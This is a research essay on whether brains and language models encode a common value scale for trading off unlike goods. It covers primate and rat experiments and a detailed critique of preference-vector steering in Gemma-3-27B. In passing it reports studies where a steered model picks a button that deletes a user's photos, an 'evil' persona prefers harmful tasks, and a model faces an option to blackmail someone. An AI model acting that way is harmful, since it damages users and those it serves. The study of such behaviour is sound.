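In another experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other, and the researchers applied 100 μA or more during one of them. The monkeys then favoured the other offer, whichever juice it was. The average exchange rate didn't change, so the effect appeared in a2 as a response bias. Ballesta and colleagues nevertheless attribute it to value. One of their two explanations is that a strong current overrides the natural activity of some cells. If this happens to a share ξ of the cells while A is on the screen, and those cells signal a fixed value V_H, the monkey compares

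(1 − ξ)V_A + ξV_H with V_B + ξV_H

The term ξV_H appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves A with only part of its value. When B is on the screen, B loses value instead. Averaged over both orders, the losses don't favour either juice.

The same current made choices noisier, but only when applied during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two. A current that strong can also affect nerve fibres leading to other areas, so it was unclear where the comparison took place. In 2022, Ballesta and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 μA.

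| Current | Exchange rate shifts towards the wider range | Response bias against the offer on screen | Noisier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 μA | No | No | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 μA | Weakly | No | No |
| 50 μA | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 μA or more | No | Yes | Yes, during the second offer |

The weak current lowered the steepness when applied during the second offer (42 sessions), but not during the first (49 sessions). It didn't systematically change the exchange rate in either case. If the current had made the values noisier, it should have had an effect during both offers, since the monkey has to work out a value each time. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison.

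They also checked for simpler causes of noise. The monkeys didn't make more errors or respond more slowly, and they weren't more likely to pick one side or repeat their last choice. Disrupted movement is an unlikely explanation because this part of the brain doesn't represent movements or positions in space, and such a weak current is unlikely to spread to areas that do.

The noise appeared at very weak currents, disappeared at 25 and 50 μA, and came back at the highest levels, which makes it harder to explain as a single effect that grows with the current. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that very weak currents mainly activate inhibitory cells.

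Lower steepness is harder to interpret in a language model, because raising the temperature also reduces steepness without affecting any comparison of values. A researcher could run the same intervention on a question such as "Which number is larger?" If those answers also become noisier, the intervention has probably disrupted choices in general.

### What switching a region off adds

Stimulation shows that a signal *can* change a choice, but researchers have to remove the signal to test whether choices normally depend on it. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, a 2018 study by Gardner and colleagues, tested this in six rats that chose between flavoured food pellets. The researchers modified cells in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex so that light would suppress them, and switched on a laser in half the trials.

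Gardner and colleagues reasoned that if this region supplies the worth of each flavour, and another region supplies the quantity, the rats should start to treat all flavours alike, and their exchange rates should move towards one pellet for one pellet. The average rate stayed at 1.65 pellets whether the laser was on or off, and the experiment could have detected a shift of about a tenth. The steepness of the curves didn't change, and rates for sets of three flavours still satisfied the multiplication rule.

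A failed intervention could explain a result like this, so the researchers also tested four of the rats on a task where each pellet requires more lever presses than the last. The rats gave up sooner with the laser on, so the light did affect behaviour that depends on this region. Jiang and colleagues had a similar control for their null result with the value axis, because steering along the boundary axis affected choices in the same test.

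The rat experiment shows that values don't all have to pass through the middle orbitofrontal cortex. The same group had earlier switched off the outer part and found no effect. Neither result rules out a currency, because several circuits may each be able to compute the values. Gardner and colleagues favour this explanation, and add that well-trained rats may not need to work out values for familiar pellets. A new pellet would be a harder test, because the rats couldn't rely on practised choices.

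Experiments on mice suggest the opposite. As Ballesta and colleagues describe it, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* found that switching off the orbitofrontal cortex made choices noisier and led the mice to fall back on habits, such as repeating their last choice or licking on one side. The two results may differ because of the species, the part of the orbitofrontal cortex studied or the amount of training.

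The effect of deleting a direction in a language model depends on what the direction encodes. If it encodes the total worth of each offer, deleting it should make the model treat all offers as equal, so the choice curve should go flat and response bias should determine the answer. If it encodes only the worth of one unit of each good, and the model still uses quantities, the model should trade 1 hour of tutoring for 1 textbook or 1 meal. If nothing changes, the researcher still has to rule out a second copy of the information before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

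### Different prices on the same scale

Exchange rates may differ between contexts even if a model uses the same currency in all of them. Suppose the charity model values 1 hour of tutoring at 2 meals when its prompt describes a famine, and at 12 meals when the prompt describes a failing school. A sensible chooser could use both rates.

A scale is *consistent across contexts* if the same probe and the same push work in each one. In the famine, the probe should give 1 hour of tutoring and 2 meals equal readings. In the failing school, it should give 1 hour of tutoring and 12 meals equal readings without refitting. If the slopes are the same, a push that raises the worth of tutoring by half should raise the number of meals equal to 1 hour from 2 to 3 in the famine and from 12 to 18 in the school.

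The scale has changed if the probe still gives 1 hour and 2 meals equal readings in the failing school, where the model trades the hour for 12 meals. It has also changed if the same push makes the model value tutoring *less*. It is a milder failure if the push works in both contexts but has half the effect in one. The options in one prompt would still share a unit, so the model could use a currency within each context, but a researcher couldn't compare readings between the two.

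This matters for shard theory, because exchange rates that vary with context could come from separate drives or from a single currency in which the same things have different values in different contexts. The rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but using the same probe and intervention in each context could.

*How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021) looked for a consistent scale in the human brain. Thirty people imagined they had crashed on a desert island with 120 everyday items. They rated how useful each item would be for lighting a fire and for anchoring a boat. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of only 0.12. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor.

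The next day, the participants lay in a brain scanner and chose between pairs of items while the goal switched back and forth. Their choices followed the ratings for the current goal and were unrelated to the ratings for the other goal or to the items' prices. In other trials, they only imagined using an item. The researchers trained a classifier on brain activity from these trials to separate more useful from less useful items under one goal, then tested it under the other.

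In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, accuracy was 51.8 percent within a goal and 52.0 percent across goals, where guessing would give 50. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, it was 54.3 percent within a goal but 50.0 percent across goals. We would expect this pattern if the ventromedial area represents usefulness the same way for both goals and the dorsolateral area uses a separate code for each. But the effects are small, and the difference between areas wasn't statistically significant.

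The study provides good evidence that the value people give items changes with their goals, but weak evidence that the scale stays the same. Like the 2013 classifiers for snacks, money and trinkets, its classifier only separated high value from low and didn't compare amounts. The participants also never chose between an item for burning and an item for anchoring, so the study had no exchange rate between goals to compare with the brain activity.

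In language models, a direction's effect can reverse during a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few exchanges, incorrect answers had higher readings along the direction than correct ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

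The researchers then included opposite-day examples when fitting the factuality direction, so that it would not depend on that instruction. The new direction still reversed on some questions after longer conversations. In one conversation, the model played a character who makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras. Afterwards, incorrect answers about chakras had higher readings than correct ones, while readings for general science questions changed little. The reversals were much weaker after the model only told a story on a similar theme.

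Lampinen and colleagues warn against assuming that a direction keeps its meaning. But their probing results partly resemble a change in the value the model assigns to each answer, because Gemma's own answers changed along with the probe readings. Without a prior conversation, Gemma answered 78 percent of the chakra questions correctly. After the conversation, it got none of them right but still answered 95 percent of the general questions correctly. A direction that tracked which answer suits the model's current role could have kept the same meaning throughout.

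Lampinen and colleagues' steering results are better evidence of a changed scale. They fitted another direction just before the model's answer, to predict whether it would say "Yes" or "No". Pushing along this direction made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation and after a conversation about whether the model was conscious, but less likely after the chakra conversation. Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

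Neither direction measured the worth of goods, and the steering used a different token position from the probing, so the two sets of results may concern different representations. But a value direction could reverse in the same way. A researcher could check for this by including a few offers whose order shouldn't depend on context, such as 6 fresh meals against 3. If the model still chooses the 6 meals in a new context but the probe gives the 3 meals a higher reading, the direction no longer measures worth there, and the researcher shouldn't interpret other changes in its readings as changes in worth.

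## The preference vector in Gemma-3-27B, tested against these requirements

Gilg and colleagues' preference vector is the strongest candidate for a value currency so far, because they built it from a language model's own choices and then used it to change those choices. Their main model was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The goods it chose between were tasks.

In each trial, Gemma saw two tasks, chose one and completed it. The researchers drew 6,000 tasks from five collections, which include real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task with the method of Mazeika and colleagues. Then they showed Gemma each task alone and recorded its activations at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. They fitted a linear probe to 4,000 of the tasks and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Because the activations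 came from one task at a time, the probe couldn't pick up the alternative or the coming answer.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.867 with utilities from a separate round of choices. Gilg and colleagues also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe to 13 and applied it to the one left out. The correlation was still 0.834. This comes close to the readout test with meals and tutoring, because the probe has to place one kind of task on a scale fitted to other kinds.

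A correlation of 0.834 leaves about 30 percent of the variation in utility unexplained. Gemma usually chooses mathematics and fiction and usually avoids harmful requests, so a probe could reach much of that correlation by ranking broad groups of tasks correctly. The equality condition concerns pairs with similar utilities, which are harder to rank. In the earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a similar probe identified the preferred task in 77 percent of pairs, compared with the maximum of about 87 percent that the fitted utilities allowed.

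The text baseline was a probe fitted to the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers. It did worse than the probe on Gemma, especially on unseen topics. The earlier write-up used a far smaller embedding model, which reached only 0.35 on unseen topics. After a reader objected, the write-up's author tried the larger model, which came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on Gemma before assistant training. The probe on the trained assistant reached 0.82, so some of its accuracy came from something the text baseline missed.

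### Scores that change while the task stays the same

A probe could predict utilities just by detecting topics, so Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's preferences while keeping the tasks fixed. After instructions such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for the targeted tasks had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in how often Gemma chose them. In a harder test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography from a liking for a subject to a dislike of it. The probe ranked the task on that subject first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

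In another prompt, the researchers told Gemma that it was an "evil" character who enjoys suffering. They paired 500 harmful tasks with benign ones on the same topics, supplied a reply that carried out each task, and read the probe at the end of the reply. The harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than their benign partners without the persona and 1.15 higher with it. With the text baseline, the harmful tasks scored lower in both cases, by 3.23 without the persona and 1.01 with it.

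The baseline still moved by 2.22, about 39 percent of the preference vector's 5.67. Both probes predict the same utilities, so the wording of the conversation can probably explain part of the change. The reversal also appeared at only one of the positions tested. At the end of the user's message, the gap between harmful and benign tasks shrank but didn't reverse. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, it didn't reverse at either position. A reading that determines the choice has to be present before the reply begins, so a reversal at the end of the user's message would have been better evidence.

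### Steering one task against another

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the preference vector to the layer 23 activations at the first task's tokens and subtracting it at the second's. They measured the steering strength, c, as a fraction of the average length of the activations at that layer. Gemma chose the first task about 1 percent of the time at c = −0.06 and about 99 percent of the time at c = +0.06. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The shift in choices was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign.

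The figures of 1 and 99 percent describe the same result. Pushing task A up and task B down is a single intervention that counts as +c for A and −c for B, so the two shares must add up to 100 percent.

Position bias can't explain a swing this large, because the researchers ran every pair in both orders. Gemma chose the steered task 99 percent of the time across both orders, so it must have chosen it at least 98 percent of the time in each. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows how much order can matter. In that study, a model steered with a pain direction could choose a button that promised relief but deleted the user's photographs. It chose that button in 92.1 percent of trials when the prompt described it first, and in 15.8 percent when the prompt described it second.

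Gilg and colleagues chose the displayed range of ±0.06 after seeing the results, and 38 of the 150 test pairs contained a task they had used to select the layer. An effect of this size is unlikely to depend on the choice of range or the overlap in tasks.

### Why the earlier effect was only 17 percent

In the earlier write-up, steering changed the chance of choosing a task by only about 17 percentage points. For a pair that starts at 50 percent, that is a change of about 0.7 in log-odds, compared with 9.2 for going from 1 to 99 percent.

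| | Earlier write-up | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the probe | 31 | 23 |
| Tasks used to fit the probe | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Pairs steered | 300 borderline pairs | 150 pairs, balanced between harmful and benign tasks |
| Strength at the reported effect | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The layer is the most likely cause. Gilg and colleagues repeated the steering at 20 layers with the strength held at 0.05 and a new probe for each layer. The effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26 and peaked at 23. Layer 31 is outside that range, although it is one of the best layers for predicting utilities.

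The choice of pairs may also have contributed. Borderline pairs should be easier to shift than one-sided ones. But the earlier study averaged over both orders before selecting pairs, so in some of its borderline pairs Gemma always took whichever task came first. That position bias would make those pairs harder to shift.

The difference in layers also complicates the case for a single value signal. The persona reversal comes from the probe at layer 32, while the evidence that a vector controls choices comes from layer 23. Probes fitted from about layer 26 onwards point in similar directions, but earlier ones differ more, so the vector that tracks the persona may only partly overlap with the one that controls choices.

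### Pushing one task alone

Steering a single task is a stricter test. If the choice depends on the difference between two values, raising task A by δ should have the same effect as lowering task B by δ:

(V_A + δ) − V_B = V_A − (V_B − δ)

So when researchers steer each task in a pair in turn, the share of choices for the steered task under a positive push and its share under an equal negative push should add up to 100 percent.

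The vector failed this test on pairs of benign tasks. A strong negative push made Gemma reject the steered task every time, but a positive push left Gemma choosing it about 50 percent of the time, so the two rates added up to about 50 percent instead of 100. In pairs with at least one harmful task, the two pushes had effects of nearly equal size.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most benign tasks so highly that a positive push can have little further effect. Results under the evil persona, which dislikes benign tasks, support this. A positive push on one of two benign tasks raised its share of choices above 70 percent. Across all kinds of pair, the share ranged from 25.7 to 71.9 percent, roughly centered on 50 percent.

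A value currency could have a ceiling, but it would work poorly for tradeoffs near the top. If 300 meals and 600 meals both reached the maximum, the model could not use the readings to prefer 600.

An experiment in the earlier write-up raises another doubt. Steering at a task's tokens changed how often Gemma chose the task, but did not noticeably change Gemma's ratings of the task on its own. Steering at the token just before the reply did change the ratings. If steering at the task's tokens had changed how much Gemma valued the task, both its choices and its ratings should have changed. The researchers used the layer-31 probe, so the rating experiment needs repeating at layer 23.

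### The same vector in other personas

Gilg and colleagues then steered six personas with the vector they had fitted to Gemma's default assistant. They picked personas with differing preferences: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. Steering both tasks moved the share of choices going to one of them from about 5 to 95 percent on average, a swing of 90 percentage points. The swing for each persona was between 81 and 96 points. Steering only one task had roughly half the effect.

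The push therefore works in the same direction in every persona, as a scale that is consistent across contexts requires. Readings on such a scale should also mean the same thing in every persona, but the evidence for this is much weaker. For the evil persona, the probe's predictions correlated with the persona's utilities at 0.243, which explains only about 6 percent of the variation. The default assistant's utilities were a worse predictor, with a correlation of −0.146.

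The researchers also fitted a probe to each persona and applied it to the others. Across the 30 combinations of the six personas, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the utilities of the persona under test, and at 0.67 with those of the persona it was fitted to. The probes carried over some general information about preference, but more of the original persona's tastes. Gilg and colleagues called the representation "largely shared across personas" in an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but the current version of the paper says only that some preference information transfers.

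Fine-tuning Qwen-3.5-122B to act as a sadist nearly eliminated transfer between the sadist and the default assistant. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked in its own context, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe predicted the preferences of all 11 fine-tuned characters better than the assistant's own utilities did.

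### Compliance, attention and assent

The vector might make Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely without changing how much it values anything. This would explain why, when Gilg and colleagues used the vector to steer answers to open questions, the evil persona became more evil while the default assistant showed no measurable increase in evilness.

The choices between tasks are good evidence that the vector does not increase compliance. If it did, a positive push should lead the evil persona to choose the harmful task wherever the push was applied. Instead, pushing up the benign task made the persona choose the benign task. Steering also worked when the persona prompt was in an earlier message, with a range of 10 to 90 percent, compared with 6 to 94 percent when the prompt and the tasks were in the same message.

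The vector may instead mark a piece of text as the thing to write about next, which is harder to rule out. A reader of the earlier write-up suggested this, and its author replied that the probe learned from single tasks, with no choice between tasks to predict. That is a good answer for the probe's readings, but it doesn't settle what happens when researchers add the vector to one of two tasks in a prompt. Gilg and colleagues accept that a task's salience could still contribute.

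Asking which task to *skip* would help to settle this. Two other steering studies have tried reversed questions, with opposite results. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* steered models towards positive or negative states while they processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and asked which zone to continue in. When the question was which zone to *avoid*, the effect reversed in every model that had shown one. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) steered a Qwen model with a pain direction and asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse. On 52 percent of prompts, the model named the harmful button in answer to both questions.

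The zone experiment can't substitute for a test of the preference vector. It found no robust effect in two of its seven models, including Gemma-3-27B, and it used a direction built from emotional passages rather than choices.

Assent is another rival explanation, as it was for the Valence-Assent Axis. The preference vector separates true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen-3.5-122B. If Gemma's scores follow a bell curve, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91 percent of the time. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher than true ones by 1.84 standard deviations.

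The vector separated true statements from false ones both when the prompt asked Gemma to say the statement and when the researchers supplied it as an answer Gemma had already given. The first result could reflect value, because saying a statement is a task and a model may prefer saying true things. But a general signal of approval, covering both welcome tasks and acceptable answers, would explain both results, and it would not have to encode how much one good is worth in terms of another.

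### What happens without the vector

Gilg and colleagues tested whether Gemma needs the vector by deleting that direction from the activations at every token. Gemma still made the same choice in 98 to 99 percent of pairs, even with the deletion at layer 23. If the vector were Gemma's only measure of worth, position bias should have decided the choices once it was deleted.

Other directions may carry the same information as the preference vector, so deleting it may still leave the model enough information to make the choice. When the researchers removed the vector and fitted a new probe to what remained, the probe predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but generalised poorly to new ones. A second direction, at right angles to the first, tracked preferences nearly as well under a range of persona prompts, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

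However, deleting random directions changed more choices, leaving between 75 and 97 percent unchanged. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a random direction can overlap with directions the model uses. If so, the preference vector overlaps with them less than a random direction does, which is surprising for a quantity that is supposed to determine the choice.

Perhaps tasks ordinarily differ very little along the vector, so that steering at 6 percent of the activations' length goes far beyond the differences that normally occur between tasks. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) found a similar gap between the effects of steering and those of ordinary differences in activations when it studied how models choose numbers. Steering had strong effects in some settings, but replacing an activation with one recorded under a different instruction or conversation history transferred little of the change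 in output on average.

Gilg and colleagues did find that natural activations at the end-of-turn token affect Gemma's choice. When they copied these activations from a prompt with the tasks in one order to a prompt with the tasks in the other order, the choice flipped in 57 percent of cases. In a smaller set of prompts, the rate was about 84 percent, but it fell to 31 percent when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. The token therefore seems to record both the position and the identity of the preferred task, which is closer to a stored decision than to an amount of value. The copying also replaced the whole activation, not just its component along the preference vector.

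The steering result also hasn't been replicated in a second model. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.946, but steering at the usual strength changed choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Strengths up to 2.0 changed them by at most 17 points. This was a pilot with ten pairs and six layers, and Qwen sends each token through only some parts of its network, which may weaken this kind of steering. Even so, it is a clear case of a value signal that researchers could decode but couldn't use to control the choice.

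### Control without amounts

A value currency has to meet the conditions of equality and control. The preference vector comes closer to meeting the control condition than any other direction in a language model, because pushing one option along it makes Gemma choose or reject that option, whatever the kind of task. But control also requires the choice to change as the new readings imply, and these tasks can't test that because they don't come in different amounts. A request for a story about a dog, for example, is a single item. Without quantities, there are no amounts at which Gemma is indifferent between two options, so there are no exchange rates and no way to check whether two rates predict a third.

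Swings that end near 0 and 100 percent would make an exchange rate hard to measure even if the amounts varied. Suppose a model treats 1 hour of tutoring as worth 2 textbooks, and its log-odds have a steepness of 4. A push that raises the rate to 8 textbooks would make it choose the hour over 2 textbooks 99.6 percent of the time, and a push that raises the rate to 20 would increase that to 99.99 percent. In 600 trials, the model would take the textbooks about twice at a rate of 8 and probably never at a rate of 20, so a researcher could hardly tell the two rates apart.

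Research on emotions provides part of what is missing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about characters who feel them. According to Williams, the main axis of variation among these vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. As the Tylenol dose a user reported taking for back pain rose from safe to dangerous, the readings shifted along this axis. They therefore responded to an amount, but of danger rather than of a good on offer.

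*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) notes that steering a base model along the emotion vectors also shifted its measured preferences in the original study. But Williams points out that Sofroniew and colleagues steered with individual emotions and never along a pleasantness axis. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, the "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less likely. If the emotions had affected that choice only through their positions on a single value scale, they should have had opposite effects.

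As of early December 2026, no published study appears to steer a value direction while varying the amounts of two goods and measuring the exchange rate. Bianco and Shiller came closest in Gemma-2-9B, where they varied the intensity of pain and pleasure but averaged the effects of steering over the prompts. Che and Wu shifted tradeoffs between values such as honesty and privacy, which don't come in amounts. Tagliabue and colleagues required larger sacrifices for relief from pain, but the sacrifices differed in kind, from a worse answer to deleted files.

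In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) steered Gemma-2-9B to be more or less willing to gamble for money, for instance to take an 80 percent chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000. Their test of risky choices used four fixed gambles. By varying the certain sum, they could have found the amount that the model treats as equal to the gamble, with and without steering. That would be an exchange rate between risky and certain money, although a change in it could reflect a different attitude to risk rather than a higher value for the gamble.

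### An experiment that varies quantities

Gilg and colleagues' task format could include quantities with a small change. For example, the model could choose between writing a charity's order for 3 hours of tutoring and writing its order for 7 textbooks. The work is nearly the same whatever the number, so the model's choice should depend on what the charity gets.

1. **Measure the exchange rates.** Offer many quantities of tutoring, textbooks and meals, in both orders, and fit a choice curve to each pair. Suppose 1 hour is worth 2 textbooks or 6 meals.
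2. **Read the orders one at a time.** Apply the existing probe without refitting it. It should give equal readings for 1 hour, 2 textbooks and 6 meals, and higher readings for larger orders.
3. **Steer only the tutoring order.** Use pushes weak enough to keep most choices between 20 and 80 percent, and test both signs. Steering both orders at once would change two values together.
4. **Measure the rates again.** Tutoring's rates against textbooks and meals should shift by matching amounts, while the rate between textbooks and meals stays the same.
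5. **Reverse the question.** Ask which order the charity should cancel. A higher value for tutoring should make the model cancel it less often.

The prediction about textbooks and meals can't be tested if the prompt doesn't mention tutoring, because there would be nothing to steer. The prompt should therefore also list a tutoring order that the charity can't place this month, and the researcher should steer that order while the model chooses between textbooks and meals.

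A further step would replace the artificial push with a reading that occurs naturally. Let v be the preference vector scaled to length 1, h the activation for 1 hour of tutoring, and r* the reading along v for 12 meals. The researcher changes h to

h′ = h + (r* − v · h) v

The new reading is exactly r*, and everything orthogonal to v stays the same. If the readings are amounts of a value currency, the model should now treat the hour as worth 12 meals, and therefore 4 textbooks. Textbooks played no part in the swap, and if the readings were a general signal of approval instead, there would be no reason to expect the number 4.

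A failed swap would be harder to interpret. Gemma kept nearly all its choices after the researchers deleted the preference vector, so other directions could still carry the hour's original worth and outweigh the new reading. If a swap fails, the next test should swap the readings along several value directions at once, including the ones that Gilg and colleagues found at right angles to the preference vector.

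## Whether choosing between unlike goods needs a currency at all

A swap of readings can also fail because the model has no value currency. The third premise of the argument for studying tradeoffs is that only a currency predicts orderly tradeoffs, so a model without one should have inconsistent exchange rates. People are a useful test case because some psychologists and neuroscientists argue that humans choose between unlike goods without a common scale.

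### Values with no scale above them

In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, the psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown argue that people compare options under *covering values*, a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A covering value is the respect in which someone compares options in a given context, such as quality as a teacher. Two covering values are *incommensurable* if no higher scale, such as utility or happiness, measures them both.

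Suppose a university has to choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has an h-index of 62 (a measure based on citations of a researcher's work) and a student rating of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. The university should hire A if only research matters and B if only teaching matters. If both matter, it has to decide whether A's lead of 22 in h-index outweighs B's lead of 3 in student rating. Walasek and Brown hold that this question has no answer, because there is no scale of "academic quality" that measures both research and teaching.

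People can still make tradeoffs within one covering value. In an example from Walasek and Brown, an increase of one standard deviation in extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and the same increase in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. To someone hiring a teacher, one standard deviation of extraversion is therefore worth 1.75 standard deviations of conscientiousness. Someone hiring a researcher could have a quite different exchange rate, so each covering value has, in effect, a local currency.

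Baron, a critic of this view, objects that some choices between unlike goods are easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept treatment without hesitation even if it raised her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that rules without tradeoffs can also produce systematic choices. A single easy choice can't settle the matter, but a simple rule would become less plausible if the woman would refuse treatment above a definite level of risk and that level rose with the severity of the infection.

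There is some direct evidence that people find options incomparable. In experiments that Walasek and Brown describe, people compared apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. When they could answer "cannot compare", they did so almost 20 percent of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. So in people too, an even split between two offers may reflect a failure to compare them rather than indifference.

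### From ranks to circular choices

A committee that can't weigh research against teaching can either follow one covering value and ignore the other, or count the covering values on which each candidate wins. Both methods need only the candidates' ranks. Knowing that candidate A leads on research by 22 points instead of 2 would help only if the committee could compare that lead with candidate B's lead on teaching.

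Walasek and Brown use a theorem about voting to argue that choosing by ranks leads to inconsistency. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can do all of the following:

- produce a consistent ranking from any set of votes
- rank one option above another whenever every voter does
- rank each pair of options without regard to the others
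- prevent any single voter from always deciding the result

Walasek and Brown put covering values in the place of voters. Suppose someone ranks three apartments on three criteria, with 1 as the best:

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size. Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent. But Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size, so the choices form a circle.

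Removing an option can also reverse a choice. In another example from Walasek and Brown, Apartment 1 beats Apartment 3 by two places on three criteria, with Apartment 2 ranked between them, and loses to it by one place on four. If the lowest total rank wins, Apartment 1 beats Apartment 3 by 13 to 15. If someone else rents Apartment 2, Apartment 1's leads shrink to one place each, and Apartment 3 wins by 10 to 11.

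Walasek and Brown call such inconsistencies inevitable, but under Arrow's theorem a chooser can avoid them by violating the last condition. Walasek and Brown describe that condition as giving every vote the same weight, which is stricter than Arrow's version. A committee that always puts research first, and uses teaching only to break ties, violates Arrow's version, and its choices are never circular. The charity rule "food comes before schooling" is consistent in the same way. But if the goods are incommensurable, no higher scale can justify putting research first.

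Circular choices can also be rare when several criteria get equal votes. Three criteria can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 5.6 percent) produce a circle. The rate is lower if the criteria usually agree. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested made circular choices in less than 1 percent of triples, which rules out equal votes among three unrelated criteria but not a rule with one dominant criterion.

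Varying the amounts is a better test. If A's h-index fell from 62 to 41, A would still lead on research and B on teaching, so a committee that used only ranks would have no reason to change its choice. A monkey that switches from grape juice to apple juice when the ratio of the amounts offered reaches a certain point is using more than ranks. But this doesn't refute Walasek and Brown, because both juices could share a covering value, such as how good a drink tastes.

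### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021) extend the doubt to the brain in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, in units that apply to every kind of good. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers, but argue that it doesn't do so by default and that the neural recordings have other explanations.

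Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex may signal relative preference. In an early experiment, these neurons in monkeys responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. A signal like this already depends on a comparison, so it can't be the input to that comparison. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons whose response to a juice did not depend on the alternative, but Hayden and Niv think most findings suggest that responses do depend on it.

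The cells may also only identify the options. If a neuron responds to three options in a random order of strength, that order has a one in six chance of matching the order of their values and the same chance of reversing it. Many cells in a population that only distinguished the options would therefore appear to encode value. This explanation is weaker for experiments with more options, since the chance of a match falls to 1 in 720 with six.

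A later result is also hard to explain if orbitofrontal neurons only identify the rewards on offer. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) had monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed the rewards, one lost its appeal faster than the other, and the neurons' responses followed this change. A signal that only identified the rewards should have stayed the same.

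Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Two cues that each predict 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one cue that predicts 0.10 ml, even if the monkey has never seen the two cues together. In 2021 they knew of no experiment that had tested this. A cell that measured the volume of liquid would also pass, so using two different juices would be a better test.

### Choosing without a value signal

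Hayden and Niv describe several ways to choose without computing values. For example, bee swarms select a nest site by sending out scouts. Sites differ in about 20 relevant ways, but each scout roughly assesses only three or four. Scouts that find a good site signal its quality to the others, and the competition for supporters continues until one site wins. No bee assesses a site's overall value, but the scouts' signals correlate weakly with it.

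A person could also find the feature on which two options differ most and choose whichever option is better on it. Walasek and Brown note that this heuristic makes many of the same predictions as a utility model, so brain activity could correlate with utility even if the brain never computed it. Critics reply that the heuristic fails for unlike goods, because a person would already need a common scale to judge whether chocolate and salad differ more in taste or in health.

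An agent can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an *actor–critic* system, the critic learns how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole, and the actor strengthens actions that turn out better than expected. In an example from Hayden and Niv, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the actor's final weights for them are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor always picks one of the two best actions, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

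Human choices sometimes fit this account. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv cite, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They later tended to choose the less punishing option over the less rewarding one, even though the less rewarding one was worth more. They seem to have learned which option to choose in each pair rather than how much each option was worth.

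But a system that learns a policy can still compute values. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 small neural networks with an actor–critic method to choose between goods in varying quantities, some of them uncertain. All 20 learned the same strategy, in which the input connections scaled each offer by the worth of its good and connections within the network compared the results. Without those internal connections, the networks could no longer choose but still carried information about value.

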